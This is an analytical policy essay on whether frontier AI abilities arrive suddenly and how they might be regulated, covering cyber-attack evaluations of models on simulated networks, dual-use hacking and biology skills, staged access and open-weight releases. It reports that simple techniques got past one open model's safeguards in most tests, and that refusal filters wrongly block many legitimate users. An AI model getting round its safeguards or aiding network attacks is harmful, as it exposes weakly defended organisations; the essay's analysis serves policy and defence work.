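Schaeffer and his colleagues tested whether apparent jumps in ability come from how answers are scored, using GPT-3 models on multiplication and addition problems. When they marked answers as simply right or wrong, accuracy on four- and five-digit answers jumped as the models got larger. When they measured how far the same answers were from the correct ones, the jump disappeared. They also generated more test questions and found that even the smallest models did better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 benchmarks, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two all-or-nothing metrics. The researchers also produced apparent jumps in image models, where nobody had reported any, by scoring the models harshly enough. Stanford HAI's *AI's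 Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* reported Schaeffer's view that people could perhaps stop worrying about unpredictable abilities in larger models.

Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this. They measured loss on six emergent tasks and found that it improved even in small models whose accuracy was close to random. But they thought that metrics without partial credit were at best an incomplete explanation, because abilities also emerged on many classification tasks, where the answer is a single choice. Measuring the loss also didn't let them predict the scale at which accuracy would start to rise sharply.

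Later work has not settled the question. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) scored partly trained models on two broad exams with continuous metrics, including the probability that the model gave to the correct answer. Performance still turned upward once the loss fell below a certain value. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures of a small model's output shifted abruptly at the same time during training. This is evidence of real reorganization inside some models, but it is far from showing that dangerous abilities arise suddenly in frontier models. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested.

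#### Predicting specific abilities

For a regulator, the cause of a jump matters less than whether anyone could have predicted it. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that performance followed a simple function of the loss on only 18 of them (39%). On the rest, scores were noisy, showed no trend, fell with scale, changed direction or rose suddenly. The pattern also depended on details of the experiment. On a test of common-sense questions, one research team's models improved along a clean curve, while another team's alternately improved and worsened.

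The 39% comes from ordinary benchmarks, and the largest models in one of the two datasets had only a billion parameters, so it is not an estimate for hacking or weapons skills. Lourie and colleagues also acknowledge that better methods may overcome the problem. But the finding weakens the case for certifying a large model by testing small ones.

*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) is somewhat more encouraging. It cites evidence that, under controlled conditions, accuracy often follows a simple curve in training compute, the amount of calculation used in training. Outside those conditions, developers train their models further in different ways, and models with similar compute end up with very different abilities. The paper therefore estimates the upper range of performance at a given level of compute. A safety regulator would probably want this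 figure more than an average, since it needs to know the worst case. However, *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) calls reliable prediction of performance on specific tasks a challenge.

### Why a jump caused by the metric can still matter

A model's underlying skill can improve gradually while the danger arrives suddenly, because some harms require completing a whole task. A thief whose 32-step attack stops at step 29 may have stolen nothing, even though getting 29 of 32 steps right would save a programmer a lot of work. All-or-nothing scoring can mislead researchers who study how models learn, but it is the right way to measure harms that require the whole task.

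Schaeffer and colleagues' result weakens the claim that dangerous abilities arrive without warning. A laboratory that had watched reliability per step climb from 80% to 90% could have forecast the result at 97%. But its staff would already need to have thought of the task, divided it into steps and tested earlier models on it. This is feasible for network attacks, which governments and developers now routinely test for. It is much harder for a danger nobody has thought of, which is what Anderljung and colleagues meant by unexpected capabilities.

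When a model becomes dangerous also depends on its user. Suppose the model completes each step 90% of the time and an attacker lets it retry each failed step once. If the second try is independent of the first, reliability per step rises to 99%, and the chance of completing all 32 steps rises from about 3.4% to more than 70% without any change to the model. An attacker could instead repeat the whole attack without retrying steps, and 20 attempts at 3.4% each give a roughly even chance of at least one success. Both calculations assume that failures do not reduce the attacker's later chances, which is unrealistic against a well-defended network, where each failure may raise an alarm.

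### Gains that come after training

Retrying is a crude form of elicitation, which means getting the most out of a model through prompting, tools or further training. Better prompting is the easiest method. In chain-of-thought prompting, the user has a model write out intermediate steps before answering. Wei and colleagues report that this beat ordinary prompting only in models with around 100 billion parameters, so a researcher who tried it on small models would have concluded that it was useless. They describe a similar pattern in fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on selected examples. One team found that fine-tuning on written instructions hurt models with 8 billion parameters or fewer and helped only much larger ones. Another team soon got the same kind of instruction-following from smaller models with a different method. The scale at which an ability appears can therefore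 fall as methods improve, and a developer's early tests may overestimate it.

Tools help because they let a model check its work instead of guessing. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress* (May 2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus attributed much of the recent advance to code interpreters, verification and harnesses (the software through which a model runs programs and receives the results). He presented this as a reason not to extrapolate from larger models. It does little to ease concerns about misuse, because an attack does the same harm whether it succeeded because of the model or the software around it.

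Models also do better when they can reason for longer. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) describes tests that limited each model to 2.5 million tokens per task. Under that limit, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt, and when the limit was removed, it solved the sixth every time as well. In its simulated attacks, AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens, and performance was still improving at that point. Attackers can use as many tokens as they can afford, so the same model may become more dangerous as computing gets cheaper.

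### Claude Mythos Preview as a test case

Anthropic's Mythos is the best-documented recent candidate for a dangerous jump. AISI first tested it on capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must break into a system to find a hidden piece of text. Mythos succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. But UC Today's *Is Claude Mythos All It’s Hyped Up to Be?* reports that it completed more than 85% of the easier "apprentice" tasks, about the same as GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's earlier Opus 4.6.

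Mythos stood out more on long attacks. AISI built a simulated corporate network called The Last Ones, where a full attack takes 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to full control. AISI estimates a human would need about 20 hours. It gave Mythos access to the network, told it to attack, and ran ten attempts with up to 100 million tokens each. Mythos finished three of them, the first time any model had done so, and completed 22 steps on average. Opus 4.6, the next best, averaged 16 steps and finished none of its ten attempts.

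Three completions out of ten against none is weak evidence of a large difference. If three completions fell at random among the twenty attempts, all three would belong to Mythos about one time in ten. The number of completed steps is more informative. The earlier arithmetic gives a rough size for the improvement if all steps were equally hard and an attempt ended at its first failure. An average of 16 steps would then correspond to a reliability of about 95.3% per step, and an average of 22 to about 97.6%, so Mythos would have made about half as many mistakes per step. That is a substantial gain, but not obviously a departure from earlier progress.

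The same calculation predicts that Opus 4.6 would finish about one attempt in five. A model with that success rate would fail ten times in a row about 9% of the time, so Opus 4.6 may have been unlucky, or some of the later steps may be harder than the rest. The results are consistent with both explanations.

A month later, AISI reported that a later version of the same model finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts. It also finished Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on industrial equipment that the earlier version had never completed, in three of ten attempts. GPT-5.5, from a different company, finished The Last Ones in three of ten attempts. So the ability was not unique to Anthropic's first version, and the main gain between April and May came without the release of a new model.

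The simulated networks had no active defenders, and the tests did not penalize the model for actions that would normally trigger an alarm. AISI concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access to a network, but AISI could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. Even this narrower conclusion is worrying, because many organizations are small and weakly defended.

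#### Whether Mythos broke the trend

AISI tracks progress by estimating a model's *time horizon*, the length of task it can complete with 80% reliability, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. For these estimates, it uses a separate set of shorter cyber tasks. In November 2025, it estimated that the time horizon of the best models was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months. Mythos and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends.

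Forecasts depend heavily on the assumed doubling time. AISI estimates that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of 16 minutes. If that horizon doubled every eight months, it would reach about 45 minutes after a year, compared with about 94 minutes if it doubled every 4.7 months. If the faster rate held, someone planning around the slower one would be wrong by a factor of two within a year, even without a sudden jump in ability.

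AISI does not claim to know whether the two models were an isolated break or the start of a faster trend. Its tests also had too few hard tasks to measure the models' full ability. Only six tasks took human experts eight hours or more, and Mythos completed all six in every attempt, even under the 2.5 million token limit. AISI can be fairly confident that the models were above the old trend, but not about how far above it they were.

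### The general trend and Marcus's objection

Marcus was writing about a different measurement, from METR, a research non-profit that estimates time horizons for software tasks. When METR added Mythos to its chart in May 2026, many people on social media panicked. Marcus replied that the headline figure of 16 hours required only 50% success, that the tasks covered only software, and that no exponential curve continues forever. He also argued that Mythos was "not actually far off trend" on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a broader measure of ability from the research organization Epoch AI. He based this on a graph by the technology writer Ramez Naam.

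Marcus's point about the index is a good answer to the claim that Mythos was a leap in general intelligence, but a weaker answer to concerns about hacking, because a broad index can hide a jump in one ability. If an index averaged 20 skills and one of them rose 20 points above its trend, the index would rise only one point above its own. Marcus expects the methods behind Mythos to work best in areas such as coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. Hacking largely shares this feature, since an attacker can usually see whether an exploit worked. His account therefore gives a reason to expect cyber abilities to improve faster than the general trend.

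His objection about reliability has a similar limit. Mythos had a time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes at 80% success, about a fifth of its horizon at 50%. That difference matters to a company that wants to replace an engineer. But a criminal can discard failed attempts, at least against targets that do not notice them, so an attack that works three times in ten may be good enough.

Being on trend also offers limited reassurance, because the trend itself is steep. AISI calculates from METR's data that, excluding Mythos, time horizons at 80% success had doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024. Including Mythos shortens this only to about 4 months. Mythos was therefore close to the existing trend on software tasks, but that trend was already fast enough to take models from minor to serious abilities within a couple of years.

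### How well forecasters did

Experts have often failed to foresee AI progress, which should be predictable if it follows a trend. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reviews predictions made in 2022 by 169 people, including experts and "superforecasters", people with exceptional records of predicting events. On four measures of AI progress, the experts had given an average probability of 24.6% to what happened, and the superforecasters only 9.7%. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which the superforecasters had thought only 2.3% likely.

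More recent forecasts erred in the same direction. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* (2026), the median expert, surveyed in late 2025, expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years earlier than forecast. But the set contained only 15 problems, as a reader pointed out beneath the article. GPT-5.2 solved five of them, while earlier models had together solved three.

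*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) also compares forecasts with the measurement of Mythos. In a survey that ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026, the median expert predicted that the longest time horizon at 80% success would be 3.4 hours at the end of the year, up from 1.5 hours. On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Mythos, which meant that models had already made most of the expected gain with more than seven months left in the year.

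Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviewed his own and others' predictions. He had expected a score of 32% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026, but the score had reached 94% by September. He blames his error on doubting that the faster progress since 2024 would continue, and on not appreciating that a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step on a steady logarithmic trend as a rise from 10% to 20%. Someone who sees the first rise as only a two-point gain will be surprised by the later ten-point gain, although the trend has not changed.

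Not all forecasts underestimated AI progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that median forecasts for benchmarks related to AI research were mostly accurate. The scenario *AI 2027*, which imagines very rapid progress towards superintelligence, overestimated the pace. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), two of the scenario's writers, calculated that quantitative progress had run at about 65% of the pace they had predicted. They later raised this estimate to roughly 75%.

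These errors are mostly evidence about people's expectations rather than about jumps in the technology. In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters across all subjects did no better than a simple algorithm that extended the current trend, though the institute notes that this was partly because many questions were about quantities that change slowly. Surprise can still be harmful when progress is smooth, since legislators who ask experts how long they have may be told they have more time than they do.

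### What the argument needs

The case for testing before release requires only that a model can cross a harmful threshold before regulators can respond, which can happen even if its abilities improve smoothly. Suppose, for illustration, that a model's error rate per step halves every five months. It would fall from 10% to 1% in about 17 months, and the chance of completing a 32-step attack would rise from about 3% to more than 70%. Whether 17 months is enough warning depends on how long it takes to notice the danger, agree on a rule and bring it into force.

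A defender of light-touch regulation could accept all this and still argue that, if progress is steady, agencies can watch the trend and Congress can act when it approaches something dangerous, without burdening every frontier model in the meantime. That argument is reasonable for abilities that someone already measures, and it would be strong if the trends were stable. But AISI, which has access to unreleased models and a team devoted to the question, nearly halved its estimate of the doubling time between November 2025 and February 2026, and by May two new models had overtaken the revised figure. A government that waited for a known danger point would also have to test new models to see how close they were, and developers may release a model before the government has the results.

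## Why useful and harmful abilities cannot be separated

If a developer learns before release that its new model can break into a corporate network, the simplest remedy would be to remove that ability and release everything else. The critics' third premise is that no developer can do this, because the skill that makes the model dangerous also makes it useful.

### The same skill in different hands

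A programmer who wants to repair a software flaw and a thief who wants to exploit it must both find it first. They read the code, notice where it goes wrong and check that the flaw is real, often by building an exploit, a working demonstration of the attack. Their work differs only afterwards, when the programmer writes a patch and the thief looks for victims. Anthropic's Mythos, for example, found a flaw in wolfSSL, a cryptography library that billions of devices use. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model built an exploit that would have let an attacker run a fake bank website that looked real to visitors. The flaw now has a patch. A model that could not build the exploit would also have been worse at showing that the flaw mattered.

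Laboratory biology has the same problem. A researcher whose cell cultures keep dying wants to know whether contamination, temperature or a bad reagent is the cause. A model that answers such questions well helps a vaccine laboratory, but it would also help someone growing a pathogen for a weapon, because both run into many of the same failures.

A developer often cannot tell whether a user intends harm. In their 2025 Knight Institute essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe an attacker who uses AI to trick an employee into giving up a password. The attack involves steps such as reading public social media profiles and writing a persuasive email, none of which is malicious by itself. The harm comes from combining the steps, which the attacker does in separate software that the model has no access to. A developer could give the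 model more context, such as the user's personal information, but Narayanan and Kapoor object that this violates the security principle of giving a program only the access it needs and creates new opportunities to steal data.

Stricter refusals therefore block legitimate users too. In an invented example, 100 of a million requests for help with software flaws come from criminals. A filter that stops 95% of the criminal requests and wrongly refuses 2% of the others blocks 95 criminal requests and about 20,000 legitimate ones. A stricter filter that stops 99% of the criminal requests but wrongly refuses 10% of the others blocks four more criminal requests and about 80,000 more legitimate ones. Even these error rates are optimistic, because a filter can achieve them only if criminals' requests look different from everyone else's.

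Useful and harmful abilities are easier to separate in some cases than in others. Few people need detailed knowledge of how to make a particular pathogen more dangerous, so a developer could probably leave it out of a model with little effect on most users. General skill at finding flaws or fixing experiments is much harder to remove without making the model less useful. Removing knowledge from one model may also not be enough. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer with a highly capable agent that lacks dangerous biological data and a much weaker model that has it. Neither is especially dangerous alone, but someone could use them together.

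### The case for regulating uses

If the same ability has good and bad uses, it may be better to regulate the uses. Andrew Ng, the founder of the education company DeepLearning.AI, made this argument in TIME in 2024 against SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest models. He compared AI to an electric motor, which can power a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. A legislature can sensibly regulate blenders, he argued, but no motor maker can guarantee that nobody will build a bomb with its product. His examples of better regulation were a Senate bill against nonconsensual sexual deepfakes and federal guidance on fake product reviews. In a written statement to the US Senate, Ng applied the comparison to rules based on a model's size, arguing that a 100-horsepower motor can do more damage than a 2-horsepower one, but that people can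 build something dangerous with either.

Narayanan and Kapoor have a better argument, because it doesn't depend on concern about burdening developers. They argue that controls on the model will either be too restrictive or fail against determined attackers, so the main defenses have to be where the attack happens. Email filters and browser protections stop fraudulent messages whether a person or a machine wrote them. For biological weapons, Narayanan and Kapoor would intervene when someone tries to obtain materials. They add that restricting models could backfire, since defenders would lose tools for finding flaws while motivated adversaries trained their own models.

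They updated this argument in May 2026 in the Knight Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, after the writer Derek Thompson suggested that AI's dangers justify extraordinary government action. They consider an intervention more extraordinary the more it restricts activity before any demonstrated harm, burdens people not directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. They prefer resilience, a society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. Their proposals include AI-assisted security testing for hospitals and power grids, rewards for people who report flaws in systems outside the technology industry, and better screening of synthetic biology orders.

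A testing law passed by Congress would be precautionary and would burden toolmakers, but it would not bypass normal lawmaking. The Commerce Department's restriction on Mythos in June came closer to meeting all three criteria. Kapoor and Narayanan consider voluntary evaluations before release a fairly mild measure that could give defenders time to prepare. They worry more about what restrictions would lead to. The US government once tried to limit encryption software because criminals might use it, and investigated a programmer for releasing some, but encryption later made online banking possible.

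The UK government's 2022 policy was that "we should regulate the use of AI rather than the technology itself" (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025, *From Turing to Tomorrow*). Existing regulators were to regulate it lightly in their own sectors. After ChatGPT appeared later that year, concern grew that this was not enough, and the government set up the institute that became AISI to monitor the risks. A new government promised in 2024 to regulate the most powerful models, but it had not done so when Ritchie and colleagues wrote.

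### What critics reply

A law on how people use AI is least likely to influence criminals. Breaking into computers and making biological weapons are already serious crimes, so another rule against using AI for them would add little. As with tort liability, the threat of punishment is a weak deterrent to offenders who expect to escape it, and some attackers work for governments that protect them. The developer is easier to find than the attacker and can act before any crime occurs.

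The motor analogy is also weak for models that developers run on their own servers. A motor maker does not know what its customers build, but a company that hosts a model receives every request and can cut off a customer. The analogy fits open-weight models better, because their developers lose this control when they release the weights.

Writing separate rules for every use of a general-purpose model is also impractical. According to openparliament.ca, Jérémie Harris of the security company Gladstone AI told a Canadian parliamentary committee that nobody could count the uses of ChatGPT, and that regulating them one at a time would be a losing game of whac-a-mole. Countries often regulate a dangerous technology at several stages. Lawfare gives the example of aviation, where US authorities approve a new aircraft before it flies and also have rules for pilots, maintenance and passengers.

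Rules on uses can also be more burdensome. Ball and Ramakrishnan discuss HB 1709, a 2025 Texas bill that would have required written risk plans and impact assessments for AI systems that could materially affect a consumer's access to work or services. The bill defined a decision so broadly that a business might have needed an impact assessment to advertise a job on social media, because an algorithm determines who sees the ad.

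These replies work against Ng, but less well against Narayanan and Kapoor, who rely on hardening systems rather than punishing users. The disagreement with them is mostly about timing, because resilience protects people only once someone has built it, and they concede that the US government has a poor record of doing so. Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, also prefers resilience. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, she accepts that AI could help people cause mass deaths but argues that a strict attempt to stop AI from spreading would damage freedom and fail anyway. A critic of light-touch regulation could agree with her about the long run and still want tests now, to gain time to build the defenses she favors.

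### Regulating the company instead

Ball and Ramakrishnan's third option is to regulate the company that develops frontier models. SB 1047 would have applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. OpenAI released a preview of o1 and the smaller o1-mini in September 2024, shortly before the governor vetoed the bill. Both models owed much of their ability to reasoning at length before answering. Ball and Ramakrishnan think the bill would almost certainly not have covered o1-mini, although it beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics. A law that instead applied to any model with dangerous abilities would give developers a reason not to look for those abilities.

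They suggest, only as an illustration, a law for any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development of general-purpose AI. Such a law could cover risks that rules about models miss, such as spies among the staff, theft of a secret training method, or a model the company uses only internally. Financial regulators already oversee banks as whole firms, since banks' products change quickly and their safety depends on the whole firm. A developer might try to evade the law by splitting its spending among subsidiaries, but courts and regulators have long experience with this tactic, and they would probably notice it because so few companies are at the frontier.

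A more serious problem is that dangerous abilities may spread to companies below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that they have no very good answer to this. Their proposal also leaves open what covered companies would have to do, which could range from disclosing risks to accepting supervision similar to that of nuclear power plants. It is therefore compatible with both light-touch regulation and binding safety rules. The proposal does not avoid the dual-use problem either, since a regulated company must still decide who may use a dangerous ability.

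### Evidence on biological misuse

How much misuse matters depends on uplift, which is how much more people can do with AI than without it. Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested for uplift in a real laboratory. They randomly assigned 153 novices to attempt a series of virology tasks with either AI models from mid-2025 or only the internet. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

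This is good evidence that those models did not turn novices into competent virologists, but nine successes are too few to rule out a substantial benefit. By a rough calculation, the 95% confidence interval runs from 9 percentage points in favor of the internet to 6 in favor of AI, and a gain of 6 points would nearly double the completion rate. The group with AI also did slightly better on four of the five individual tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant.

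Developers' own documents suggest that newer models are more dangerous. In its *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026), Anthropic stated that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed CB-2, its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. This is compatible with the trial, which studied novices using models about a year older. But Anthropic was assessing its own model, whereas researchers outside the AI companies ran the trial. No comparable trial with 2026 models appears to have been published.

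OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, in its version of April 2025, divides dangerous abilities into High and Critical levels. The table simplifies the definitions.

| Threshold | What the model could do | Developer's judgment in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biology and chemistry: High | Give people with basic training meaningful help in creating known threats | OpenAI treats its recent models as High |
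| OpenAI, cyber: High | Remove obstacles that limit the scale of attacks | GPT-5.3-Codex in February, as a precaution |
| OpenAI, cyber: Critical | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help | GPT-6 Astra in September |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | Help to create novel chemical or biological weapons | Mythos 5 has not crossed it |

A precautionary rating means that the developer cannot rule out the ability, which is a much weaker claim than having shown it.

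### Evidence on cyber misuse

On September 1, 2026, OpenAI designated GPT-6 Astra its first model at the Critical level for cyber, about seven months after it first treated a model, GPT-5.3-Codex, as High. The company made both judgments itself, under its own framework. It has some commercial interest in appearing to have the most powerful model, but the designation also obliged it to restrict a product it wanted to sell.

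The independent evidence is better for Mythos. AISI tested the model's attacks on simulated networks. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while trying out the model, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Anthropic's Opus 4.6. Skadden's *Mythos, Glasswing and the View From the UK GCHQ* (2026) reports that Shehzad Charania, legal director of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, believes frontier AI in general is increasing the speed and scale at which people can find flaws.

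But these findings are about what models can do, and harm depends on how quickly defenders respond.

### When defenders have the advantage

A tool that finds flaws does not automatically favor attackers. Software companies can search their own code before release, with better access than any outsider. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that automated tools have long found flaws on a scale no human could match and, though freely available, came to be used mainly for defense. Ng (2026), in *AI Regulations Must Balance Innovation and Risk*, expects the same of AI eventually. But he calls the danger during the transition a "legitimate risk", even though he had campaigned against SB 1047. He regards the voluntary review in the June executive order as a reasonable compromise.

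The transition is dangerous because defenders who find a flaw must still confirm it, write a patch and persuade users to install it, whereas an attacker needs only one flaw that someone has left unpatched. Anthropic reports that patching a serious flaw found by Mythos takes two weeks on average. If users then took six weeks to install the update, they would be protected about ten months before attackers who needed a year to find the flaw themselves. But if attackers had a similar model and needed only two weeks, users would be exposed for six weeks.

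The advantage also varies by target. A large software company can update its products quickly, but a hospital may depend on old equipment that nobody maintains. Kapoor and Narayanan recall that in the early years of the internet, 15-year-olds brought down leading shopping sites and search engines before defenses improved. Biology has no equivalent of a software update that can protect everyone within weeks, so defenders rely more on keeping materials and equipment from attackers.

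### Project Glasswing

Staged access gives an ability to selected defenders before it becomes generally available. Anthropic tried this with Mythos through Project Glasswing, which it launched on April 7, 2026. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* describes the aim as giving defenders a "head start" and lists launch partners including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organizations that maintain critical software also received access, and Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits. The US government also took the danger seriously. FAI reports that Federal Reserve Chair Jay Powell and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called an urgent meeting of bank leaders.

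In its May 22 update, Anthropic said that its partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in their own software. The internet services company Cloudflare alone found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them at those levels. Anthropic also used Mythos to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can inspect and reuse. The model found 6,202 flaws there that it estimated to be serious.

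Anthropic had 1,752 of these checked, nearly all by six outside security firms. The reviewers confirmed that 1,587 (90.6%) were real and 1,094 (62.4%) were as serious as the model had estimated. If the remaining findings are of similar quality, about 3,900 of the 6,202 are serious. The firms were working with Anthropic, so their checks are less independent than AISI's tests, but they are much better evidence than the model's own estimate. Anthropic reported no comparable check of the partners' 10,000.

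The patches came much more slowly. Anthropic had reported about 530 serious flaws to open-source maintainers, and only 75 had been patched. It had yet to report another 827 confirmed flaws. Some maintainers asked the company to slow down because they were already struggling with too many poor AI-generated bug reports. Businesses were faster with their own code. Customers of another Anthropic product used Opus 4.7, a model already on general sale, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

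In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier complained that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust figures it would not explain. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. Anthropic has a reasonable defense on the patches, since many of its reports were recent and publishing details of an unpatched flaw would help attackers. But it could have kept its public record current without publishing those details. Garrity (2026), who has tracked the project for the security company VulnCheck, found that Anthropic did not update its list of disclosures for more than three months after May 22.

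On June 2, Anthropic extended the project to about 150 more organizations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that a major attack on most of these partners could affect more than 100 million people. Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, and said that, to its knowledge, nobody had yet developed safeguards strong enough for a general release. But Fable 5, the public derivative of Mythos, went on sale within weeks. The head start was short, and when it began to run out, most of the open-source flaws Anthropic had reported by late May had no patch.

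### OpenAI's restrictions on Astra

OpenAI staged access to Astra differently from Anthropic, which had initially withheld Mythos altogether. OpenAI began releasing Astra on September 3 but reserved its most powerful cyber features for a small group of testers. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests. OpenAI plans to give more defenders access with fewer restrictions through its Daybreak program.

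The public model still has the skill, so OpenAI has not separated useful abilities from harmful ones. It relies on safeguards to recognize and refuse dangerous requests, so it faces the same choice between letting criminals through and turning defenders away. Vetting customers helps, because a person's employer and record are better evidence of intent than the wording of a request. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program similarly removes some safeguards for security professionals with a legitimate purpose.

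Vetting becomes harder as the number of users grows. Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers will need the most advanced cyber tools. If a program admitted 200,000 of them and only one in a thousand approvals was wrong, 200 unsuitable users would have access.

### What staged access implies for a binding rule

Staged access shows that a regulator needs more options than approving or refusing a release. Refusing to release Mythos would have prevented its use for repairs, while an unrestricted release would have given it to attackers and defenders on the same day. A binding rule could instead let an authority approve access for certain users, require safeguards for everyone else, and widen access as defenders repair their systems. Toh and Jain (2026) propose a similar system in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*. Basic models would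 be open to all, more capable ones would require registration, and frontier models would be available only to vetted organizations, with a record of who used them. Public bodies rather than developers would run the system.

The main argument for a rule is that one developer's restraint protects nobody from a rival that releases a similar model without safeguards. A rule could bind every developer under the government's jurisdiction, though not those abroad. It could also make decisions more predictable. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* describes how the White House intervened over access to Mythos without specific authority to block a model or a concrete threshold for doing so. According to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, Dean Ball opposes the June executive order partly because the administration classified the details of how its voluntary reviews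 would work. His objection suggests that a statute should at least publish its criteria and let developers appeal.

Giving some defenders early access leaves others waiting. *The Making of a Mythos*, from the Indian defense institute MP-IDSA, warns of an imbalance between those inside the program and those outside it, and urges India to replace or modernize old systems. Within one country, early access could also give large companies an advantage over smaller competitors. An authority could reduce this problem by selecting defenders based on how many people depend on their systems, and by setting a date when it must widen access or justify the delay.

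A rule that applied only at release could come too late. Transformer quotes a comment by the policy writer Dave Kasten that Anthropic had been using Mythos internally for about a month before the US government knew of it. During that time, a thief or a disloyal employee might have obtained the model, and no defender outside the company had begun to use it for repairs. If staged access is meant to give defenders time, a developer's duty to notify the government should begin when it first finds the dangerous ability.

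## How fast dangerous abilities spread and how fast law acts

Early access helps defenders only until attackers get a similar model. The critics' fourth premise is that attackers will get one before the law can act. Recent measurements suggest that models anyone can download trail the best closed models in hacking ability by roughly four to seven months.

### How an ability spreads

In 2026, dangerous abilities spread fastest when a rival developed them independently. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the first version of Mythos, on April 7 (Chmura, 2026, *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*). OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on April 23, only 16 days later. It was the second model to complete one of AISI's simulated attacks from start to finish, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. OpenAI had almost certainly trained GPT-5.5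 before learning what Mythos could do, so Anthropic's restraint did not slow OpenAI down.

A weaker company can also imitate a stronger one through distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may help explain why Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, does much worse than US models on the hardest exploits. Distillation requires access to the original model, so withholding that model can slow imitators, though not rivals who work independently.

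Publishing a model's weights gives its abilities to anyone with enough computing power. On August 14, the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and warned that the model was very good at finding and exploiting security flaws. For that reason, the company said it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it strengthened the safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The weights went online on August 28, according to KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026).

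A thief who copies a model's weights gains everything that publishing them would give, and the developer may not notice. Outsiders who only get into the developer's service gain less. In April, Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* mentioned reports that a group of unauthorized users had gained access to Mythos and other Anthropic models. It did not describe any theft of the weights. A developer can cut off such users once it identifies them, but they will still know about any flaws they have already found.

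### Why nobody can recall published weights

A developer can switch off a model it hosts, as Anthropic did with Mythos and Fable 5 after the Commerce Department restricted access to them in June. The restriction covered only foreign users, but Anthropic could not quickly separate them from American ones, as Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) explain in *Sovereign by necessity?*.

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer ban users, improve the safeguards on existing copies, withdraw the model or monitor copies on private systems, as AISI explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. Users can also remove the refusals that the developer trained into the model. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of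 the time in Anthropic's simulated tests. Anthropic competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, so its findings deserve some caution, but AISI also found that safeguards barely hindered its tests of earlier open models.

If a court ruled the day after publication that Z.ai had acted illegally, it could fine the company and order websites to remove the files. The fine might discourage the next release, but neither measure would delete copies on private machines. For open weights, how fast the law acts therefore matters less than whether it acts before publication.

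Running a model is harder than downloading it. KIberblick gives 217 GB as the minimum for GLM-5.3, far more than an ordinary laptop can handle. That requirement keeps out casual users, but a criminal group can buy or rent the hardware.

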